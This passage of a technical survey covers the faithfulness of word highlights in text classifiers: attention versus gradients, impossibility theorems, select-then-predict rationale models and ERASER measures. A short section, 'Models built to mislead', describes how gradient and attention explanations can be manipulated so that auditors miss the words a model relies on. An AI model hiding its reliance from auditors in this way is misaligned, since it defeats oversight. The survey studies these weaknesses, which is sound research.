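An attention weight is an imperfect score for word i because it belongs to the vector hᵢ, which the encoder computed from the whole text. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected in 2017 that a word can also affect an LSTM's output through its memory, so the weights show only part of its influence.

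Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention heat maps on classification, question answering and inference tasks. They compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradient and by deletion, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With an LSTM encoder, the average correlation with gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across tasks. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to between 0.50 and 0.79.

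They then changed the attention weights while keeping the vectors fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the output by no more than 0.01 in classification. The weights they found often differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste", but quite different weights, which emphasised words such as "was", gave the same prediction. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words are decisive in those cases.

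Jain and Wallace concluded that one can't say a model made its prediction because it attended to particular words. They conceded that gradients aren't ground truth either, and that the model might never produce the attention weights they constructed.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the attention weights rank the vectors correctly, ignoring what the encoder had done to the words. In trained classifiers that label reviews or sort questions by topic, they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

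Removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights carry information. But with a recurrent encoder and attention over sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. A more telling experiment removed vectors in order of importance until the decision changed. For 10 of the 16 models with encoders, ordering vectors by the gradient with respect to each attention weight required fewer removals than ordering them by attention weight in more than half of the texts. For all 16, the gradient order required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it required more.

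The encoder made a large difference here too. Without one, far fewer removals were enough, and attention ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many vectors. This helps explain why Jain and Wallace could change the attention weights so much with little effect on the prediction, though redundancy in the text can also make this possible. In "superb and moving film", even a model with no encoder could put nearly all its attention on either adjective and reach the same prediction.

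### The reply, and the case for saliency methods

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to how Jain and Wallace built their alternative attention weights. They argued that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with all its others, and that choosing new weights separately for each text breaks this connection. An average film review has 179 words, so the search has many weights to adjust and only one number to match, and it would be surprising if it failed. They also argued that people offer attention as *an* explanation, not the only one, so finding another doesn't refute it.

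They proposed four tests, each run on LSTM classifiers. One replaces the learned attention with equal weights for all words. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by less than 0.01, so attention hardly mattered to those models. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrains the model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies between runs. Attention was fairly stable on short film-review sentences but varied a lot for the records without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's extreme alternatives look less remarkable for those records.

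To build a fairer adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On long film reviews, the adversary's attention differed greatly from the original's, yet its F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. The differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, but Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the result supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

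The remaining test went better for attention. They took a simple network that processes each word without any context and forced it to use attention weights from elsewhere:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
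| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The numbers are F1 scores. The LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, and the adversary's weights mostly hurt its performance. Learned attention therefore picks out words that are useful for the task, rather than arbitrary ones. But a word can be useful to a second model even if the first model didn't rely on it, so the test is weaker evidence about faithfulness, and the trained adversaries remain a problem for anyone who wants a single true explanation of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter say much the same.

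Bastings and Filippova thought the debate had overlooked methods designed to show a model developer which input words mattered for a prediction. Gradients, relevance propagation and deletion account for the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle, where the vectors already mix information from different words. Attention is convenient, but a gradient takes only one line of code and one extra pass. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

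This argument seems right for the purpose they specify, and it doesn't depend on how the experiments come out. But it doesn't show that any particular saliency method is faithful, and Bastings and Filippova decline to endorse one. They still see a place for studying attention itself and for serving other users, such as people who finish a task faster with a heat map. They also warn that text classification may be the wrong task for settling the question, since setting all attention weights equal barely hurts a text classifier but badly damages a translation model.

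Researchers still use attention to explain predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides of the debate, agrees with the reply, and uses the attention on a legal case's sentences to explain which statutes apply. As a sensible precaution, it then checks how predictions change without the most-attended sentences.

### Scaled attention and value zeroing

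An attention weight says how much of a vector enters the sum, but not what the vector does once it is there. A model could put a weight of 0.6 on the vector for "film" and then disregard everything in it. Multiplying the weight by its gradient corrects for this:

scaled attention = αᵢ · ∂f/∂αᵢ

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient applies gradient times input to the attention layer instead of the embeddings. Serrano and Smith used this product as one of their rankings, and it often needed slightly fewer removals to change the model's decision than the gradient alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras later found that it worked well on BERT classifiers. However, it still scores vectors that already contain information from other words.

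Transformers add a further complication because a residual connection carries each token's own vector around the attention step and adds it back afterwards. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measured how much each token's new vector comes from other tokens and how much from the token itself. Other tokens made up considerably less than half of the combined contribution, although earlier work had assumed that attention and the residual connection count equally. Raw attention weights therefore exaggerate how much a layer mixes information between tokens.

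Value zeroing, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced, measures the mixing by experiment. In a Transformer, the vectors that attention adds up are called value vectors. To find how much token j influences token i in a given layer, one sets the value vector of j to zero, leaves the attention weights as they are, and recomputes the vector for i:

influence of j on i = 1 − cos(original vector for i, new vector for i)

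*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses these distances, rescaled to sum to one, to trace which words in a sentence shape the representation of a later word. The method resembles deletion, but it keeps the token in the sentence and removes only its contribution to one layer. Unlike attention weights, it also accounts for the residual connection. In the 2023 experiments, it did better than earlier methods in three kinds of evaluation, all on text encoder models. However, a token that strongly influences another token's vector may not affect the prediction, because later layers may not use the change.

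### Models built to mislead

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) note in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* that adversarial methods can distort gradient-based scores without changing the prediction. One such method adds a component to the model that has large gradients but almost no effect on the output.

In the toy model, let c be the switch for "film", and add the small term 0.01 · sin(200πc) to the score. This term is 0 whether the word is present or absent, so the prediction stays the same for every possible version of the review. Yet the gradient for "film" is now 2π, or about 6.28, while the gradients for the adjectives are still 0, so a gradient highlight would mark "film".

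Integrated gradients give "film" a score of 0 when the integral is exact. But an approximation with 100 evenly spaced points gives "film" 6.28 again, because every point lands on a peak of the ripple. The completeness check, which the gradient alone lacks, would catch the error here because the total comes to 9.22 instead of 3.

Attention can also be manipulated. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on a set of "impermissible" words while demonstrably still relying on them. An auditor would not see those words highlighted in the heat map. Manipulation of gradients or attention is unlikely to arise by accident in this form, so the danger is greatest when the model's supplier has something to hide. But the examples also show that models can make the same prediction with very different gradients or attention weights.

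### What the impossibility results prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, which holds even when no one is trying to mislead. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which their advocates present as reasons to trust them.

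The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models can combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Under these conditions, for any two ways the output might respond to small changes in one input, such as rising and falling, no rule based only on the attribution can be guaranteed to tell them apart better than random guessing.

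The proof is easiest to see for a model f with a single input whose baseline is 0 and whose actual value is 1. Completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). Two functions that agree at 0 and 1 therefore get the same score, even if one is rising at 1 and the other is falling. Linearity extends this to models with many inputs. In general, for any local behaviour and any number, there is a model that has that behaviour and receives that number as its score.

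Words are either present or absent, whereas the theorem concerns inputs that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. A similar ambiguity is easy to construct for words, though. All three of these models give the full toy review a score of 1.5 and the review without adjectives a score of −1.5:

| Model | Integrated gradients for each adjective | Gradient for each adjective | Drop in score when "superb" is deleted |
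|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough: −1.5 + 3 · min(1, a + b) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The words add up: −1.5 + 1.5a + 1.5b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both words are needed: −1.5 + 3 · max(0, a + b − 1) | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

Neither the integrated gradients nor the Shapley values change from row to row. Reading 1.5 as "the score would drop by 1.5 without this word" is correct for one of the three models. The plain gradient, which looked inadequate for the first model, differs across all three models.

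Bilodeau and colleagues find the same reversal in general. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to them, while complete and linear methods may not. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, since most methods recover them correctly. It doesn't cover LIME either, but that doesn't mean LIME is reliable.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks behave this badly, so they also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. For integrated gradients,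 a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one of minimum values, and they see no way to know the right baseline in advance. None of the experiments used text, so it is uncertain how large the problem is for word highlights.

The dependable alternative is to put the question to the model directly. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, testing n random changes of size up to δ detects a sensitivity of ε with probability at least

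1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. This can be expensive. In their example with ten inputs, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model. If the question is only what happens without one particular word, a single deletion answers it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (able to decide every pair) at once. Equally good models can rely on different features in a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the next. Words of praise tend to occur together in reviews, so two training runs may produce different highlights, each correct for its own model.

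## Models that select words first and predict from them alone

In a select-then-predict model, the selector passes only the highlighted words to the predictor, so nobody has to estimate afterwards how much the predictor relied on other words.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design for neural text models in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, where they called the selector the generator and the predictor the encoder. They trained both parts on texts with their correct labels, as for an ordinary classifier, without marking which words the selector should choose. Training therefore judges a selection only by how well the predictor does with it, and at the start the predictor does badly with every selection.

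### What the training rewards

The selector reads the full text and gives each word a probability of being kept. A random draw turns each probability into a 0 or a 1, and the resulting list is the mask z. The predictor sees only the words with a 1. For numerical labels, such as star ratings, the cost of a mask is

cost(z) = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term penalises every word kept. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between kept and dropped words, which favours unbroken phrases. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that without such penalties the selector could keep the whole text, making the model an ordinary classifier.

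The toy model from the earlier sections can serve as a fixed predictor here. With a label of 1 for "positive", λ₁ = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.02, the review "superb and moving film" has these costs:

| Words kept | Squared error | Words | Switches | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.668 | 0 | 0 | 0.668 |
| "superb" | 0.033 | 1 | 1 | 0.103 |
| "moving" | 0.033 | 1 | 2 | 0.123 |
| "superb", "moving" | 0.033 | 2 | 3 | 0.193 |
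| "superb and moving" | 0.033 | 3 | 1 | 0.203 |
| all four | 0.033 | 4 | 0 | 0.233 |

The highlight with the lowest penalty is "superb" alone. Its penalty is lower than that of "moving" only because "superb" is at the edge of the text, which causes one switch instead of two. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that "superb" is the stronger word.

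### Why the mask blocks gradients

Ordinary training adjusts each parameter according to how much the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Suppose the selector keeps "superb" with probability 0.60. To draw the mask value, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.35, and keeps the word because 0.35 is below 0.60. If the probability rises to 0.61, the word stays and the loss is the same, so the gradient is zero. The mask value changes only when the probability crosses 0.35, and it has no gradient there because it jumps.

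The average loss over all possible masks changes smoothly with the probabilities, but there are too many masks to compute it exactly. A text of n words has 2ⁿ masks, and the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average 145 words, so a review of average length has more than 10⁴³ masks.

They therefore used REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient of the average from a few sampled masks. It relies on a short identity:

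∇ E[cost] = Σ cost(z) · ∇p(z | x) = Σ p(z | x) · cost(z) · ∇log p(z | x) = E[cost(z) · ∇log p(z | x)]

Here the gradient is with respect to the selector's parameters, and the sums run over all masks. The loss for a given mask doesn't depend on those parameters, so we only need to differentiate the mask's probability, which is smooth. In practice, one estimates the gradient by drawing a few masks, multiplying each mask's loss by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. The predictor can learn from the same masks by ordinary gradients.

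Any one of these estimates can have the wrong sign. Suppose that, for the two-word review "superb film", the selector always drops "film" and keeps "superb" with probability 0.5. The loss is 0.103 if it keeps "superb" and 0.668 if it drops it. The gradient of the log-probability, with respect to the score that the selector converts into a probability, is 0.5 if the word stays in and −0.5 if it goes. Multiplying the loss by this gradient gives an estimate of either 0.052 or −0.334. Their average, −0.141, is the correct gradient, and since training moves against the gradient, it makes keeping "superb" more likely on average. But in the half of draws where the selector keeps "superb", which is the better choice, the estimate is positive, so the update makes keeping it less likely.

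Subtracting the average cost, 0.386, before multiplying solves the problem in this example, because both draws then give −0.141. In a real review it only reduces the problem, because a single cost is the feedback for 145 decisions. If a mask contains the decisive phrase and twenty useless words, all of those words become more likely to be selected. The predictor also keeps changing during training, because it learns from whichever words the selector sends.

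Lei and colleagues saw poor highlights in the early rounds of training and good ones after a few more. But *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) and *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) both reported that the selector tended to collapse, keeping either the whole text or nothing. Both teams had to search at length for workable settings and then impose a fixed highlight length at test time.

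### Results on beer reviews and forum questions

Lei and colleagues tested the model on reviews that rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. For 994 reviews, people had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. The table gives the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
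| Highest attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Select-then-predict | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

All the methods kept 13–14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other two aspects. The select-then-predict results look excellent, but the test is fairly easy because any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "a". Lei and colleagues had also filtered the training data to keep reviews in which the ratings diverge. A beer that looks good usually also gets a good rating for smell, and the average correlation between ratings is 63.5%, so a selector trained on unfiltered reviews could do well by picking words about the wrong aspect.

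The model was also used to find similar questions on a technical support forum, where people paste in long error messages and digress. Mean average precision was 53.0 when ranking by the full body of a question, 54.6 when ranking by selected words that made up 12% of the text, 55.6 when they made up 33%, and 60.0 when ranking by the question's title. So selecting words can improve accuracy when most of the text is noise.

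### HardKuma: random masks with usable gradients

REINFORCE is unnecessary if the randomness can be separated from the parameters. The model first draws a random number u independently of the selector, then computes the mask value as a smooth function of u and the selector's outputs. Gradients pass through this function as through any other layer.

A popular version, the Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to a word's score and passes the sum through a steep S-shaped curve. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) trained Lei and colleagues' model this way for faster and more stable convergence. *MIL-BERT* (2026) describes REINFORCE as the method people used before the Gumbel-softmax became popular. However, the plain Gumbel-softmax produces mask values that come close to 0 without reaching it, so a little of every "dropped" word still reaches the predictor.

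Bastings and colleagues wanted smooth gradients and exact zeros. Their distribution, HardKuma, starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The selector outputs an a and a b for each word. Drawing a mask value takes three steps:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

The second step stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third sets everything below 0 to exactly 0 and everything above 1 to exactly 1. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.057 and therefore z = 0, u = 0.5 gives z = 0.575, and u = 0.9 gives t = 1.076 and therefore z = 1. About 16% of draws give 0 and 21% give 1. The remaining 64% or so fall in between, where the mask value varies smoothly with a and b.

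The probability of an exact 0 has a simple formula, so one can also compute the expected length of the highlight directly and differentiate it. Bastings and colleagues use this to request a length, for example 10% of the text. During training, the weight of the length penalty rises while highlights are too long and falls while they are too short. (They tried the same with REINFORCE-trained masks, and it was unstable, with the selector sometimes keeping every word.)

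At test time, each word gets 0, 1 or an intermediate value, whichever is most probable under the selector's a and b, rather than a random draw. A word with an intermediate value is only partly in the highlight, with its embedding scaled down, though papers generally count it as selected.

On the beer reviews, HardKuma raised the share of selected words that were correct from 80.5% to 89.8% for palate, with smaller gains on the other aspects. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, it reached 45.8% accuracy using about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the REINFORCE version and 47.4% for a classifier that read all the text. Most of the words it dropped had neutral sentiment.

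### Sparsemax and entmax: attention with exact zeros

It is also possible to have exact zeros without any randomness. Softmax attention gives each word a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, which is never zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replace it with the list of non-negative weights summing to one that lies closest to the scores. The solution subtracts one threshold τ from all scores and sets negative results to zero:

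pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − τ)

where τ is the value that makes the weights sum to one, and zᵢ here is a score, not a mask value. Suppose the four words of the toy review score 1.4, 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. If only the two highest stay in, their weights sum to one when τ = (1.4 + 1.0 − 1) / 2 = 0.7. The next score, 0.2, is below 0.7, so two is the right number.

| Word | Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
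|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1.4 | 0.464 | 0.620 | 0.7 |
| "and" | 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0 |
| "moving" | 1.0 | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.3 |
| "film" | −0.3 | 0.085 | 0 | 0 |

The 1.5-entmax column comes from a family of functions that Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, built to connect softmax and sparsemax:

pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The α-entmax function equals sparsemax at α = 2 and approaches softmax as α approaches 1. For any α above 1, it can produce weights of exactly zero. At α = 1.5, the weights fall smoothly to zero, and an exact algorithm computes them nearly as fast as softmax.

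Sparse attention is much easier to train than a random mask because the same text always gets the same weights, and the gradient is exact and requires no sampling. In the example, raising the score of "superb" by 0.1 raises its sparsemax weight by 0.05 and lowers that of "moving" by the same amount. Sparsemax can replace softmax in an existing model without other changes to the training procedure. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) replaced softmax with entmax throughout Transformer translation models, which lost no translation quality on any of four datasets and trained at 75 to 90% of the usual speed. Treviso and Martins replaced softmax with sparse attention in sentiment and topic classifiers and got nearly the same accuracy.

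That accuracy comes partly from a weakness shared with softmax attention. The weights apply to vectors that already mix information from the whole text, so the vector for "and" can carry the information that "superb" came just before it. A model could give "superb" a weight of zero, put all its attention on "and", and still base its prediction on "superb", because the zero weight removes only that word's own vector from the sum. Lei and colleagues' mask removes words before the predictor's encoder mixes any information.

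Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparse attention makes models easier to interpret on three text classification tasks. They found only a weak relationship between an input word and the encoder's vector at the same position, whether or not attention was sparse. They also found no other way to trace the sparse weights back to a small set of influential words, and concluded that sparsity may even make attention less suitable as an explanation. This seems a fair criticism of the usual attention heat map, at least when the encoder freely mixes information from different words.

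A model could limit the mixing itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes attention sparse in every layer of a Transformer, so that little information moves between positions. In a small model trained to add two-digit numbers, the sparse version attends first to the two digits it has to add, then to the carry only if there is one. The standard version also adds correctly but spreads its attention widely. Two-digit addition is very different from classifying film reviews, so this result may not carry over to such tasks.

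### SPECTRA: a budget for the mask

Another answer is to use the sparse weights as a mask on the words themselves and pass the result to a separate predictor. Guerreiro and Martins take this approach, but point out that sparsemax offers no direct control over how many words survive or whether they form phrases. Their method, SPECTRA, adds both. Somewhat simplified, it finds the mask that maximises

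Σ sᵢzᵢ + Σ rᵢzᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ²

with every zᵢ between 0 and 1 and Σ zᵢ no larger than a budget B. The sᵢ are the selector's scores, and the rᵢ reward keeping neighbours together. The squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores, so that gradients can pass through it, and still leaves many values at exactly zero.

With the four scores above and no reward for neighbours, a budget of 1 gives the mask 0.7, 0, 0.3, 0, which is the sparsemax result. A budget of 2 gives 1, 0.1, 0.9, 0. The budget limits the sum of the mask values rather than the number of words, so the second mask includes three words at least partly.

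In tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, the same method can select matches between the two sentences instead of single words. SPECTRA can limit the number of matches and pass information from the first sentence to the predictor only through them. With at most six matches, the F1 score on MNLI was 0.68, compared with 0.75 when the predictor also received the first sentence directly. On SNLI, a collection of simpler sentence pairs, a limit of four matches lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.82.

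### FRESH: borrow the scores, then train again

Jain and colleagues drop joint training. Their method, FRESH, scores the words by applying any post-hoc method to an ordinary classifier, keeps the top-scoring words or span, and trains a second classifier on these snippets alone. The second classifier makes all the predictions.

No gradient has to pass through the selection, so training doesn't need REINFORCE. The borrowed scores also don't have to be faithful to the first classifier. If they are bad, the second classifier gets unhelpful words and becomes less accurate, but it still sees only the snippet (and the question, for tasks that have one). Training a separate network to select the words makes it possible to add human highlights as training data. Adding them improved results slightly on clinical-trial abstracts but not on questions about passages.

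The table gives F1 scores with their range over five random seeds. For each dataset, it shows the better form of each method. All the models use BERT or a close variant.

| Task (share of text kept) | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) |
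| Clinical-trial abstracts (10%) | 0.73 | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) |
| Long film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) |
| Questions about passages (20%) | 0.68 | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how much text remains. Keeping 30% of the words in the long reviews leaves over 200, and the predictor loses little accuracy without the rest. F1 falls by 9 points in the short sentences, where keeping 20% leaves three or four words.

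On the film-review sentences, FRESH varies far less between runs than Lei and colleagues' jointly trained model, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 when only the seed changed. On clinical-trial abstracts, however, FRESH varies a good deal too. Its results also depend on the scores it takes from another model. With gradients instead of attention, FRESH reached only 0.70 on the film-review sentences, below the average for Lei and colleagues' model, which it was meant to improve on.

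Jain and colleagues also asked people to label 100 texts per task from the highlights alone. When the highlights were unbroken spans from long film reviews, people were right 92% of the time with FRESH and 88% with Lei and colleagues' model. They were right 84% of the time with a random span of the same length, so most of that accuracy comes from how often reviewers repeat their verdict. On questions about passages, people were 4 percentage points more accurate with FRESH's spans than with random spans, and less accurate with spans from Lei and colleagues' model than with random ones.

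### Stable accuracy, unstable highlights

In 2021, Guerreiro and Martins compared these methods in one setup, running each with five random seeds. The first two columns of results show F1 scores for classification, and the last shows the F1 score for word-level overlap with human highlights.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Hotel reviews | Highlight overlap, beer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
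| REINFORCE, average cost subtracted | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.17 (0.14–0.19) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| Sparsemax | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

The REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax rows use the top-scoring words. Deterministic selection does better in most cases, and its results vary less. The popular Gumbel-softmax did worse than REINFORCE on film-review sentences but much better on hotel reviews.

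The most worrying result in the table is HardKuma's last entry, where the overlap with people's highlights for beer reviews ranged from 0 to 0.90 because the selector returned empty highlights with some seeds. Its prediction error on the same dataset ranged only from 0.016 to 0.020, so someone monitoring the error alone might not notice the problem. Sparsemax avoids this collapse but determines the highlight length automatically, from 2% of the words in long film reviews to 17% in short sentences.

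HardKuma's scores also depend heavily on tuning, so comparisons of these methods partly reflect how much effort went into each. It scored 0.80 on film-review sentences in Guerreiro and Martins' experiments and at most 0.60 in Jain and colleagues' experiments. Guerreiro and Martins tuned it carefully and kept its original selection rule, which they found critical. Jain and colleagues didn't search for good settings and forced a fixed length on its selections at test time. They also suspect that zeroed embeddings disrupt a BERT model whose lower layers stay frozen, as theirs did.

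Treviso and Martins compared the accuracy of these models with that of other recurrent classifiers. On short film-review sentences, accuracy was 86.2% with softmax attention, 86.3% with sparsemax, 84.1% with HardKuma and 82.0% with the REINFORCE model. A linear classifier that disregards word order got 82.5%, so the REINFORCE model lost the neural network's entire advantage over it. Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy here, but in this setup the encoder still reads the whole text.

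### Pretrained encoders

Most of the early models read text with small recurrent networks. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that BERT selected worse words than these networks did, even though it represents words much better. On the smell ratings of the beer reviews, the overlap between the model of Lei and colleagues' highlights and people's highlights was 41.8 (F1, out of 100) with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. Three newer variants of the design lost between 10.7 and 14.5 points when BERT replaced the one-layer network.

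The BERT version often predicted correctly from words that look useless. In 48% of the test texts, the prediction was right even though the highlight covered at most a fifth of the words people had marked and at least 30% of the highlight was punctuation or function words such as prepositions. The section after next discusses how a predictor can succeed on such input and why this is a problem for the guarantee these models are supposed to offer.

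Yuan and colleagues argue that deep Transformers make selection hard because they mix information across tokens. By the last layer, the vectors within a sentence have become so alike that a selector struggles to tell a decisive adjective from a comma. They measured this convergence in BERT and two related models. Their method, PLMR, uses the earlier layers of the pretrained model to select words and discard irrelevant tokens, and the later layers to predict. The full text also guides the predictor, but only during training. They report overlap with human highlights up to 9% higher than for methods with recurrent networks and up to 17% higher than for earlier methods with pretrained models. These results support their explanation, but PLMR changes several things at once, so other changes may explain part of the gain. Overlap with human highlights measures plausibility, so the gain doesn't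 show that the highlights have become more faithful.

FRESH had already used BERT in 2020 with good accuracy. Its predictor trains on a fixed set of snippets, which probably avoids the worst problems of training two networks together. Jain and colleagues didn't report the same overlap measure, though, so we can't compare the two directly.

Other recent work changes the selector's training objective. The selector is usually trained to find the words that best predict the label, and *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) finds that this objective has diminishing returns. Once some informative words are selected, adding the rest barely improves the prediction, so training does little to make the selector find them. The toy review is an extreme case, where the first adjective lowers the error from 0.668 to 0.033 and the second doesn't lower it at all. The paper proposes selecting the parts of the input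 that the network's weights can use, without reference to the final prediction.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different fault, in which the selector creates a correlation between the chosen words and the label that the original data don't contain. The method searches for such correlations by attacking the predictor, then trains the predictor not to learn them. On six text classification datasets, with both recurrent networks and BERT, it significantly outperformed recent methods and did as well as or better than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The approach is therefore still competitive for its size, although far stronger models than that version of Llama are available.

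*MIL-BERT* applies the design to documents too long for a standard Transformer, where reading only selected excerpts also saves computation. It gives performance guarantees for idempotent selectors, which keep everything when run again on their own selection.

Predicting from selected words alone can still reduce accuracy. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) found that predictions from selected evidence alone were significantly worse than predictions from the full report, with or without the selected evidence added. Adding the highlight to the full report may well be the sensible choice for an investigator, but a classifier that reads the full report can again use words outside the highlight.

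## How the faithfulness of a highlight is tested

Nobody knows the correct highlight for a real network's prediction, so each test measures a proxy for faithfulness, and a good score means something different in each test.

### Keeping the words and deleting them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, propose two measures of faithfulness. For a text x with predicted class y and highlight r, they are

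sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

Sufficiency is the drop in the predicted class's probability when only the highlight stays, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlight goes, so a high value is good. (Some papers flip the sign of sufficiency to make higher better, which makes tables from different papers easy to misread.)

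For the toy review, "superb and moving film", the two measures give:

| Highlight | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 | 0 |
| "superb", "moving" | 0 | 0.635 |
| "film" | 0.635 | 0 |
| all four words | 0 | 0.635 |

"Superb" alone has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness, because "moving" keeps the probability at 0.818 when "superb" is removed. "Film", a word the model doesn't use at all, also has zero comprehensiveness. Highlighting the whole review gets the best possible score on both measures, so comparing scores is of little use unless the highlights have similar lengths.

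A good sufficiency score means that the model would predict the same class about as confidently from the highlighted words alone, but not that it relied on them when it had the full text. The question that Feng and colleagues cut down to "did" would get a very good score, −0.13, because the model is more confident with that word alone than with the full question. A good comprehensiveness score means that the model is less confident without the highlighted words, but the cause may be the missing evidence or the damage to the text.

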